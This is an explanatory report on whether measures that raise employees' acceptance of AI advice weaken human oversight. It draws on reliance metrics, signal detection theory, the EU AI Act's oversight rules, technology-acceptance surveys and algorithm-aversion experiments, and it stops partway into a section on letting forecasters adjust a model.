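# Does raising acceptance of AI at work weaken human oversight?

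## What acceptance, reliance and oversight mean

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise employees who make decisions. For example, a program scores a job application or marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and an employee decides whether to follow its advice. The system is of no use to the employer if staff ignore it, so employers and designers try to raise acceptance, which is a person's willingness to use an AI system. Steps taken to raise acceptance, called acceptance measures, include explaining the advice, training staff, letting users adjust the output and showing them evidence that the system is useful. Employers and regulators also expect the employee to provide human oversight, which means noticing the system's errors and correcting or stopping the system.

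So they ask the same person to welcome the system and to doubt it. Whether the first request undermines the second matters because much of the case for using AI in high-stakes work depends on oversight. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer for a decision legally and ethically, and that society expects people to audit what AI systems produce. A measure that raised acceptance but made reviewers less likely to catch errors would weaken this safeguard as use of the system grew.

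Psychologists have described both too little and too much reliance on machines. Algorithm aversion is choosing human judgment over an algorithm known to be more accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having it. Efforts to raise acceptance are meant to reduce algorithm aversion. If one did so by producing automation bias, it would still look like a success in a survey of people's willingness to use AI.

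### Willingness and behaviour

Acceptance is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people whether they intend to use a system. Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice in an actual decision. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*. They gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chat assistant for reading factory data, then asked how willing they would be to rely on that system for later decisions. They call this willingness "intended reliance" and treat it as something that precedes reliance but may not lead to it.

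Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust a system but have to use it anyway. A rise in survey scores is therefore weak evidence that oversight has weakened or improved, and finding out requires data on the decisions people make.

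### Four outcomes and two rates

When a person receives AI advice, the advice is right or wrong and the person follows it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct override |

An override is a human decision that replaces the AI's recommendation, so both cells on the right are overrides, but only the lower one is useful. The share of right advice a person follows and the share of wrong advice they follow together summarise the table. The difference between these two rates measures discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Someone who follows 80% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice shows no discrimination.

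The table does not include scrutiny, the effort a person spends checking AI output before accepting it. A reviewer who checks a correct recommendation for ten minutes and then accepts it produces the same record as one who clicks "accept" at once. The difference is visible only when the advice is wrong, so the follow rate for wrong advice is more informative about oversight than the rate for correct advice. It is also harder to measure, because a good system gives little wrong advice.

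Many studies report coarser measures. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported the share of decisions that agreed with the AI. Accuracy combines all four outcomes, and agreement combines correct reliance with overreliance. Thirteen experiments measured overreliance directly, but only eight measured underreliance.

### A worked example

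Suppose a clerk decides whether each of 100 claims meets a rule, and an AI advises yes or no on each one. The AI's advice is right for 80 claims. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting the advice is correct exactly when the advice is wrong. At first, the clerk follows 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. The clerk therefore decides 68 claims correctly: 56 by following right advice (70% of 80) and 12 by rejecting wrong advice (60% of 20).

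The employer now introduces a measure to raise acceptance, and the clerk follows 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. Correct decisions rise to 78, but the clerk catches only 6 AI errors, down from 12. A measure that helped the clerk tell right advice from wrong might instead have moved the rates to 90% and 20%.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions | AI errors caught | AI errors missed | Right answers rejected |
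|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 68 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| After a general shift towards yes | 90% | 70% | 78 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| After better discrimination | 90% | 20% | 88 | 16 | 4 | 8 |

"More reliance" can mean that the clerk follows advice more often whether it is right or wrong, or that the clerk has become better at telling the two apart. To know which has happened, an evaluator needs to see how often the clerk follows right advice and how often the clerk follows wrong advice. The rate for right advice alone would not distinguish the second row from the third, and neither would a rise in accuracy, which occurs in both.

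The AI working alone would have scored 80. After the general shift, the clerk and the AI together still score 78, because the clerk catches six errors but also rejects eight right answers. A human reviewer adds accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are correct, which is true only in the last of the three rows. The number of errors caught is no better as the only measure, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors but decide only 20 claims correctly.

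Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that psychologists use to describe how well an observer tells a signal from noise, puts the same distinction in exact form. Berger and colleagues treat the follow rate for right advice as the hit rate (HR) and the follow rate for wrong advice as the false alarm rate (FAR). The standard formulas turn these into two independent quantities:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

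c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. d′ measures discrimination, and c measures the general tendency to reject, so a negative c means a tendency to accept. For the clerk, d′ is 0.78 before the acceptance measure and 0.76 after it, while c moves from −0.14 to −0.90. By these measures, the clerk's ability to spot errors has hardly changed, but the clerk has become more willing to accept. If discrimination improves instead, d′ rises to 2.12 and c moves only from −0.14 to −0.22.

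There is no agreed point at which reliance becomes excessive, so a study could report either verdict on the same data. Figliè and colleagues list several tests, including whether people follow advice more often than the system is accurate and whether they follow wrong advice more often than right advice. In the clerk's second row, reliance is excessive by the first test, because the clerk follows 86% of all advice and the system is accurate 80% of the time. It is not excessive by the second, because the clerk follows wrong advice far less often than right advice.

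Real decision-makers are often more sceptical than the clerk. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When people's own answers differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those rates imply weak discrimination between right and wrong AI answers (a d′ of about 0.4) and a clear tendency to reject the AI's answer.

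The best argument for acceptance measures is that AI is sometimes much more accurate than the people it advises. In one of the ten datasets, where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Simply taking the AI's advice more often would have made them much more accurate. It would also have made their oversight meaningless, though people performing near chance could provide little useful oversight anyway.

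### What each kind of error costs

Mistakes often differ in how much harm they do, but a count of correct decisions weights them all equally. Someone who wrongly rejects a correct AI answer may lose an hour to rework, whereas a missed AI error may leave a patient undiagnosed.

Suppose a missed AI error does k times as much harm as a wrongly rejected right answer. The total harm from the clerk's mistakes is 24 + 8k before the acceptance measure and 8 + 14k after it. Accepting more of the AI's answers therefore reduces harm if k is below about 2.7, but increases it if k is higher, even though the clerk's accuracy improves in both cases. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers brings the total to 8 + 4k, which is lower than the starting total for any value of k.

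The break-even point depends on how accurate the AI is. If q is its accuracy, and the two follow rates rise by Δh (right advice) and Δf (wrong advice), then

k* = q Δh / [(1 − q) Δf]

If the clerk's behaviour shifts in the same way but the AI is right 95% of the time, k* rises to about 12.7. If the AI is right 60% of the time, k* falls to 1, and the shift does not even raise the share of correct decisions. Persuading people to accept a very accurate system is therefore much safer than persuading them to accept a mediocre one, unless the few remaining errors are catastrophic.

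The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. If the reviewer thinks the advice is right with probability p, following it has an expected loss of k(1 − p) and rejecting it an expected loss of p. Following is better when p exceeds k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad and about 91% if missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting correct advice, so no single level of willingness to follow advice suits every job. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) also uses signal detection theory to model checking an AI's work.

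This kind of trade-off also occurs outside invented examples. Berger and colleagues used their datasets to test an arrangement in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. Compared with ordinary AI advice, this raised overall accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 10.4 points on cases where the AI was right and fell by 11.9 points on cases where it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the arrangement led to roughly eight fewer wrongly rejected AI answers per hundred cases and just under three more missed AI errors. It is therefore beneficial overall unless a missed error is at least about three times as harmful as a wrongly rejected answer. That is surely not a concern for sorting book reviews, but somebody should consider it before adopting the arrangement for skin cancer.

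### Appropriate reliance

Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, usually defined as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This definition has two difficulties.

Agreement between a person and an AI doesn't show that the AI influenced the person. If a clerk would have answered yes anyway, and the AI also answers yes, the clerk will appear to have followed the advice, even though it had no influence. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants answer alone, then see the AI's advice and decide whether to revise. Researchers can then count how often people abandon their own wrong answer for the AI's right one, and how often they keep their own right answer when the advice is wrong. However, few workplaces make staff commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and doing so may well change how people check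 the advice.

The other difficulty is that the usual definition depends on how a decision turned out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that people don't know the correct answer when they decide. If an AI is right more often than the clerk and nothing in a case suggests an error, following the AI is the better choice, even when it proves wrong. The definition also gives odd results. In several experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet most of their losses came from accepting its wrong advice, which counts as overreliance.

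Their alternative starts from a reliance level, which is the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare four scores.

- R is the best expected score that an ideal decision-maker could reach by choosing, case by case, between the person's answer and the AI's.
- R₀ is the score from always using whichever of the two is better on average.
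- Rᵐ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must side with the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, but who picks the best cases for it.
- B is what the participants actually scored.

The loss from relying too much or too little is (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀). The loss from poor discrimination is (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀).

Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice, some of it accompanied by explanations. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants sided with the AI more than was ideal, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from siding with it on the wrong questions rather than from siding with it too often. On this evidence, lowering people's general trust in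 the AI would have barely improved their performance.

There are two reasons for caution. Bansal and colleagues deliberately matched the AI's accuracy to that of their participants, and when the two are equally accurate, the overall level of reliance can make little difference to performance. Guo and colleagues also estimated their ideal decision-maker from the same data they used to judge the participants, which makes it a demanding standard, though they report that a coarser estimate led to the same conclusions.

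In this report, overreliance means following advice that is wrong. The term describes an outcome and implies no blame, because even a careful person with a good system will sometimes follow wrong advice.

### What the law expects of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include many tools for recruitment, credit and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

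One clause of the Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this as an attempt to de-bias human oversight by legal means. Article 14 requires that oversight can be effective and gives the overseer the power to act, but it doesn't set a share of errors that an overseer should catch. A clerk could know about automation bias, have a working override button and still follow 70% of wrong advice without obviously putting anyone in breach. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, by requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control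 and asylum.

Article 13 covers the information an overseer receives. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must come with instructions that state its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that may reduce it, and the oversight measures. Where applicable, the instructions must also include information that helps users interpret the output. In the terms of the worked example, overall accuracy mainly helps a reviewer choose how readily to say yes. Knowing when the system is likely to fail helps with discrimination, because the reviewer can then tell which cases to distrust.

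Article 4, on AI literacy, applies well beyond high-risk systems. The definition of AI literacy, which the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* page reproduces for German companies, covers the skills to deploy AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities and risks. A single training course can therefore both promote acceptance and prepare people for oversight, though it may be better at promoting acceptance. Peh and colleagues remark that knowing that AI models make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure. They cite a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of them based on performance. The Act treats overseers as a separate group. In a legal commentary, Cabral (2025) distinguishes the literacy duty from Article 26(2), which requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the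 necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not all apply yet, and the EU changed several of them in July 2026. The original Article 4, still described on the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page, required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. The legislators said the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

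The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 13, 14 and 26. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit Articles 13 and 14 for AI in some regulated products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

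AI literacy, by contrast, has been a legal duty since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of its enforcement. In December 2026, an ordinary European employer must therefore already take some steps to teach staff about AI, while the specific duty to ensure that those staff can correct high-risk systems is still a year away.

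## Workplace surveys that measure willingness to use AI

Many researchers who study AI at work measure only acceptance, then examine which beliefs are associated with it. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) gives two typical survey items, "I would find the technology useful in my job" and "I would find the technology easy to use". Both come from the technology acceptance model, a theory from the 1980s about why people use or ignore new computer systems.

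### The technology acceptance model

Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Companies were buying office software that staff could use or ignore. Developers tested how well people performed with a prototype, but generally not whether they would choose to use it. Davis wanted to predict that choice from a short demonstration, before a company had spent much on the system (*A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, 1985). The model has four steps.

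1. The design of a system affects how useful and how easy to use people think it is. Perceived usefulness is the belief that using the system would improve one's performance at work. Perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take no physical or mental effort.
2. Ease of use makes a system seem more useful, since someone who spends less time struggling with software gets more done.
3. Both beliefs shape the person's attitude, meaning how favourably they feel about using the system in their job.
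4. Attitude determines how much they use it.

Davis wrote the model as a set of linear equations. In slightly simpler notation, the last three steps are:

USEF = Σ aᵢXᵢ + b·EOU + ε

ATT = c·EOU + d·USEF + ε

USE = g·ATT + ε

Here Xᵢ are the system's design features, EOU is perceived ease of use, USEF is perceived usefulness and ATT is attitude. The small letters are weights that researchers estimate from data, and ε is whatever the equation does not explain. The chain ends with use of the system. Davis acknowledged that he was "leaving the use-performance issue aside for the moment", so no term represents whether people who use the system do better work.

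In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) presented a questionnaire with six questions on how useful people think a program is and six on how easy they think it is to use. Davis tested it in two studies with 152 users of four programs. In one study, perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and perceived ease of use correlated at 0.45.

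*User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) tested a version of the model that added intention to use the system as a step between attitude and use. Researchers can ask about intention before anyone has used the system, but it is a loose guide to behaviour. Davis and colleagues gave 107 people a one-hour introduction to a program and asked whether they intended to use it. The answers had a correlation of 0.35 with use 14 weeks later, accounting for only about 12% of the variation in use. Intention measured at the end of the 14 weeks had a correlation of 0.63 with use, accounting for about 40% of the variation.

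The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), published in 2003, merged the model with seven rival theories. It added social influence (whether people who matter to an employee think he or she should use the system) and the organisation's support for using it. In 2012, Ghazizadeh, Lee and Boyle proposed an automation acceptance model for machines that take over part of a person's task. They added trust and the fit between machine and task, and allowed for trust to change as people use the machine. Trust matters more for such machines than for a word processor because the user can't easily see or redo everything the machine has done.

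### The survey of 1,224 workers

In *Navigating workplace AI adoption*, Nguyen, Watson and colleagues (2026) added trust to the technology acceptance model and applied it to AI at work. They surveyed employed adults in the United States, 1,047 recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 177 through advertisements on Meta's social media platform. The average age was 40 in the Prolific group and 33 in the Meta group, and more than half of each group had at least a bachelor's degree.

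Participants rated statements about AI in the workplace from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered usefulness, ease of use, trust, attitude and intention. One of the three intention items was "I would be willing to pay some money to use AI in the workplace". This item seems better suited to customers than employees, so the researchers repeated the analysis without it and reached the same conclusions.

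They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once, while controlling for age, gender, race and education.

| Path | Prolific group (1,047) | Meta group (177) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness → attitude | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Trust → attitude | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Ease of use → attitude | 0.19 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Ease of use → usefulness | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Attitude → intention | 0.30 | 0.35 |

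In the Prolific group, workers who trusted AI one point more on the five-point scale had attitudes about 0.56 points more favourable, other things being equal. A one-point difference in attitude went with about 0.30 points more intention to use AI. Multiplying the two gives 0.17, the part of the link between trust and intention that runs through attitude. The same calculation for usefulness gives 0.13. Trust had no significant link with intention except through attitude. None of these patterns differed significantly by gender, education or whether the person held a leadership position.

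The link between ease of use and intention, through attitude, was 0.06 in the Prolific group but 0.03 and not significant in the Meta group. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that employees may care more about whether AI helps them than about how easy it is to use, or that ratings of ease partly reflect people's opinion of their own abilities. They warn against attributing the Meta result to that group's small size alone. However, the group's 95% confidence interval (−0.04 to 0.29) easily includes 0.06, so the two results don't really conflict.

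Ease of use also has a longer route to intention, because people who find AI easy to use tend to find it useful. In the Prolific group, this route adds 0.10, which brings the total through attitude to 0.16, nearly the same as for trust. Ease of use therefore seems to matter mainly through its link to usefulness.

These links are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the direction of each link comes from the theory, not the data. Workers may trust AI because they already use it. Second, the measures overlap. Nguyen and colleagues define trust as a willingness to use a system because it seems dependable, which makes it less surprising that trust goes with an intention to use AI. In the Meta group, answers about attitude and intention were so similar that the two scales narrowly failed a standard test of whether they measure different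 things, though they passed once the researchers dropped the item about paying.

### What the outcome leaves out

The more serious limitation for human oversight is the choice of outcome, which was intention to use AI. Nguyen and colleagues asked about AI in general and showed participants no recommendations, right or wrong, so they did not measure anyone's ability to catch an error. Two employees who both strongly agree that they intend to use AI would receive the same score, even if one accepts nearly everything it produces and the other checks its output and rejects most of the mistakes.

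The survey is designed to count more use of AI as success. An employee who has watched a tool fail repeatedly and doesn't intend to use it again gets a low score, and the research is meant to help organisations raise such scores. The survey also counts trust in a poor system as much as trust in a good one because it doesn't measure accuracy, whereas a good overseer trusts a system only as far as its accuracy warrants.

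Nguyen and colleagues recommend that future studies measure the actual use of AI. That would be an improvement, but it would not show whether employees notice when the AI is wrong. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* tested the model on an e-mail system and measured actual use instead of self-reports. A similar log for an AI adviser would record only that an employee consulted it.

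Researchers built these models to explain why people don't use systems, which is a real problem. Davis and colleagues point out that computers cannot improve an organisation's performance if people don't use them, and they describe resistance among managers and professionals as widespread. *Predicting User Intentions*, which compared the technology acceptance model with a rival theory, similarly starts by observing that people sometimes ignore systems that could improve their performance. An employee who ignores an AI much more accurate than they are, as in the hotel-review task that Berger and colleagues analysed, will make many avoidable mistakes. It also made sense for Davis to leave performance out of the model, because he was adding to performance tests that developers already ran.

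This defence works better for the software of the 1980s than for AI that gives advice. Davis's laboratory experiment used two programs for drawing business charts, and people who use such programs more often don't hand over any decisions to them. With an AI adviser, "use" can mean asking for a second opinion or copying the answer, and an intention to use AI could refer to either.

Davis also had in mind systems that people could choose whether to use. Nguyen and colleagues point out that senior managers may introduce AI at work with little input from employees. If employees have to use a system, employers learn less from their willingness to use it, and how carefully they use it matters more.

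### The advice employers receive

Research on acceptance shapes the advice experts give employers. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, of the Wharton School, reviewed 197 articles on AI in organisations. They distinguish acceptance from adoption (the decision to put a system in place) and from usage (how often and how intensively people work with it). Studies identified trust as a predictor of adoption more often than any other factor, and Yalcinkaya and Bidwell rank fear of job loss second.

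They therefore recommend building trust through evidence that a system is reliable, transparency about how it reaches decisions, and a responsive, personal and human-like manner. To reduce fear, they suggest teaching staff new skills, opening up career paths and designing rewards so that employees share in the benefits. They describe good training as one of the top solutions for increasing use, and also suggest that employers find enthusiastic employees to promote the tools to colleagues.

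Some of these measures could help people spot errors more than others. Evidence of reliability can help if it covers the circumstances in which the system is less accurate, as do the instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act calls for. A human-like manner doesn't help people spot errors, and it could make them trust an inaccurate system more. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell cite a study by Mirowska and Arsenyan in which more human-like AI teammates seemed less eerie and gained more initial trust. Enthusiastic colleagues could have a similar effect. The review reports that people trust AI more when their teammates do, and trust gained this way need not depend on how well the system handles a particular person's work.

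Yalcinkaya and Bidwell address errors by describing Gupta and Garg's proposal to record the inputs, policies, exceptions and approvals behind each decision an AI agent makes, so that the organisation can audit it. These records would help an auditor who reviews a decision later, but they would help the employee who has to accept or reject the output only if that employee had the time and a reason to read them.

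The way organisations measure adoption could further weaken oversight. According to Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, organisations often report adoption as the percentage of active users or the proportion of departments that use AI. An employer could easily turn either figure into a target, which would reward people for opening the tool. If one employee finds a mistake in an AI summary of a contract and writes her own, while a colleague forwards his AI summary without reading it, both count as active users. If the target is frequency of use, an employee who stops using the tool for tasks it does badly will fall behind one who keeps using it for them.

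A target for the number of corrections would have the opposite fault, because staff, like the claims clerk, could meet it by rejecting all the AI's advice. It would be fairer for the employer to check a sample of finished work and estimate how often staff followed the AI's advice when it was right and when it was wrong. The survey of 1,224 workers can't show how employees would respond to any of these targets, because Nguyen and colleagues leave the rewards and punishments attached to AI adoption for future research.

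### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They recruited 319 people through Prolific who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically, which is closer to a measure of scrutiny than of willingness to use AI. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate what the AI produced.

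Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. When asked what this involved, 125 of the 319 participants described checking the output against clear criteria, such as whether a piece of code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. One nurse checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. But 30 people described writing or revising their prompts, so critical thinking in this survey covers more than scrutiny.

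Participants reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for confidence in AI was −0.69, so each extra point of confidence was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking. For a task with a 59% chance of critical thinking, the chance would be about 42% if confidence were one point higher. Participants reported more critical thinking when they were more confident in their own ability (0.26, or about 30% higher odds per point) and in evaluating the output (0.31, or about 36% higher odds per point).

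Lee and colleagues also measured general trust in generative AI, which is closer to what acceptance surveys measure, and found no detectable relationship with whether people reported thinking critically (−0.01). This result does not rule out an effect, because the regression also included confidence in the AI for the specific task, which Lee and colleagues suggest may have absorbed it. If general trust makes people confident about particular tasks, and that confidence makes them check less, the whole effect would appear in the coefficient for task confidence. People with more general trust did report less effort in four of the six kinds of thinking that the researchers asked about, including evaluation.

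Participants said that AI reduced the effort of evaluation in 55% of the examples where evaluation was relevant, and increased it in 16%. Lower effort is not necessarily a bad sign. Lee and colleagues note that people who report less effort may be thinking just as hard with help from the AI, may have left the thinking to the AI, or may be thinking less. They may also be confusing the effort of the whole task with the effort of thinking critically about it.

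The most common reason participants gave for not thinking critically was trust in the AI or reliance on it, cited by 83 people. However, 58 described difficulty in inspecting the output (for instance, because they didn't know the subject), 55 considered the task trivial, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job used AI to save time and said, "[I] don't have much room to ponder over the result". Making this person more sceptical of AI would probably change little while the quota stayed the same.

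Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation. Task difficulty could explain much of the correlation. People tend to be confident in AI on easy tasks, where there is less need to check, and accepting a spelling correction without much thought may be a sensible use of time. The regression controlled for whether a task involved creating something, finding information or getting advice, but not for how hard it was or how serious an error would be. The effect could also run the other way, because people who rarely check the AI's work find few mistakes and so have little reason to lose confidence in it.

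The survey also relied on self-reports, and Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into using AI with putting less effort into thinking critically, particularly when they were happy with the result. The researchers did not independently check whether the AI's output was correct, so they could not tell who had caught an error and who had missed one. Confident workers may have skipped checking without missing any errors, and some workers may have accepted a mistake even though they reported thinking carefully.

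All the participants already used AI every week, and 72% were under 35. The survey therefore leaves out the reluctant employees whom efforts to raise acceptance are meant to persuade. To learn whether persuading them makes them check the AI's advice less, researchers have to try to raise acceptance in a randomly chosen group, then compare how that group and the others respond when the advice is wrong.

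## Forecasters who were allowed to adjust a model

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran some of the best-known experiments that try to raise acceptance in a randomly chosen group. They let some people adjust a statistical model's forecasts and recorded whether this made them more willing to use the model. The idea came from their earlier research on algorithm aversion, in which people rejected a model that forecast better than they did.

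### Seeing a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of a series of real former students. They then forecast each student's success as a percentile, so 70 meant that the student had outperformed 70% of the class. A statistical model also made forecasts from the same facts.

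The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

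The model was more accurate than people in every group. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the three studies that used this task. In two more studies, with 410 and 1,036 people recruited online, participants forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Even so, in all four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Seeing a human's less accurate forecasts did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

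Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of practice forecasts, and the model was more accurate for 610 of them. People who had seen the model do better were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although this difference was not significant in the smaller airline study. Pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain this result, because the same thing happened when people chose between the model and another participant's forecasts.

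Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people had expected far too much. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It got about 6 right, and participants who had seen its forecasts expected 15. In the first admissions study, people who had seen both sets of practice forecasts thought 37% of the model's forecasts and 32% of their own fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. Judging by the bonuses, the true figures were about 18% and 14%. They overrated the model even after seeing its mistakes, but they overrated themselves by about as much. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

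A good overseer should lose confidence in a system that turns out to be worse than expected. These participants did, but they mistakenly abandoned the model for something less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people would accept algorithms far more readily if they did not see the errors. An employer could therefore raise acceptance by hiding a system's errors, but reviewers would then know less about where it fails.

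### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments found that people prefer advice from an algorithm, a tendency that Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, named in their title. They asked people for an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise. They then calculated how far each person had moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

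A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Someone who first guessed 143 and then moved to 153 would score 0.5. All participants saw the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The average score was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The team asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and these researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice.

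The two sets of findings are compatible. Nobody in the appreciation experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had also either preferred the model or been indifferent before they saw how it performed. The choices differed as well, because most of the aversion studies asked people to choose between a model and their own judgment, whereas the appreciation studies mostly compared an algorithm with another person.

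Logg and colleagues tested whether people's willingness to use a model depends on the alternative. They gave 403 people the airline task with no information about past performance. Of those who could otherwise use another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those who could otherwise use their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but participants were more confident in themselves than in another participant, which helps explain the difference.

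Employees who review AI advice usually compare it with their own judgment, and sooner or later they see it fail. Both make people more averse to the advice, and expertise may too. In another experiment, 70 people who worked in US national security gave less weight to advice from any source than 301 members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. However, most of the advice was good, so ignoring it was bound to reduce accuracy. The exception gave a 12% chance of international sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and sanctions were imposed on 29 December. Logg and colleagues scored this forecast together with two others, so the result does not show whether the experts' scepticism helped them when the advice was poor.

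Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that neither tendency holds in all situations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes one by Lu, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, and colleagues, who used 163 studies to try to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 papers. They concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer humans. They also found a stronger preference for AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, which is another reason not to treat a survey of willingness as a measure of reliance.

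Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from experiments on 76,142 consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If one randomly chosen person rated an AI and another rated the human alternative, the human would get the better rating about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. Employers should therefore check whether their staff are averse to AI before trying to overcome that aversion.

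### A small amount of control

In their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reasoned that people who dislike unavoidable errors might accept an imperfect model if they could correct some of them. *Management Science* published the paper in 2018 with three studies. An earlier manuscript has four, and its Study 3 became Study 2 in the published paper. The figures below come from the text the journal accepted, except where the manuscript is named.

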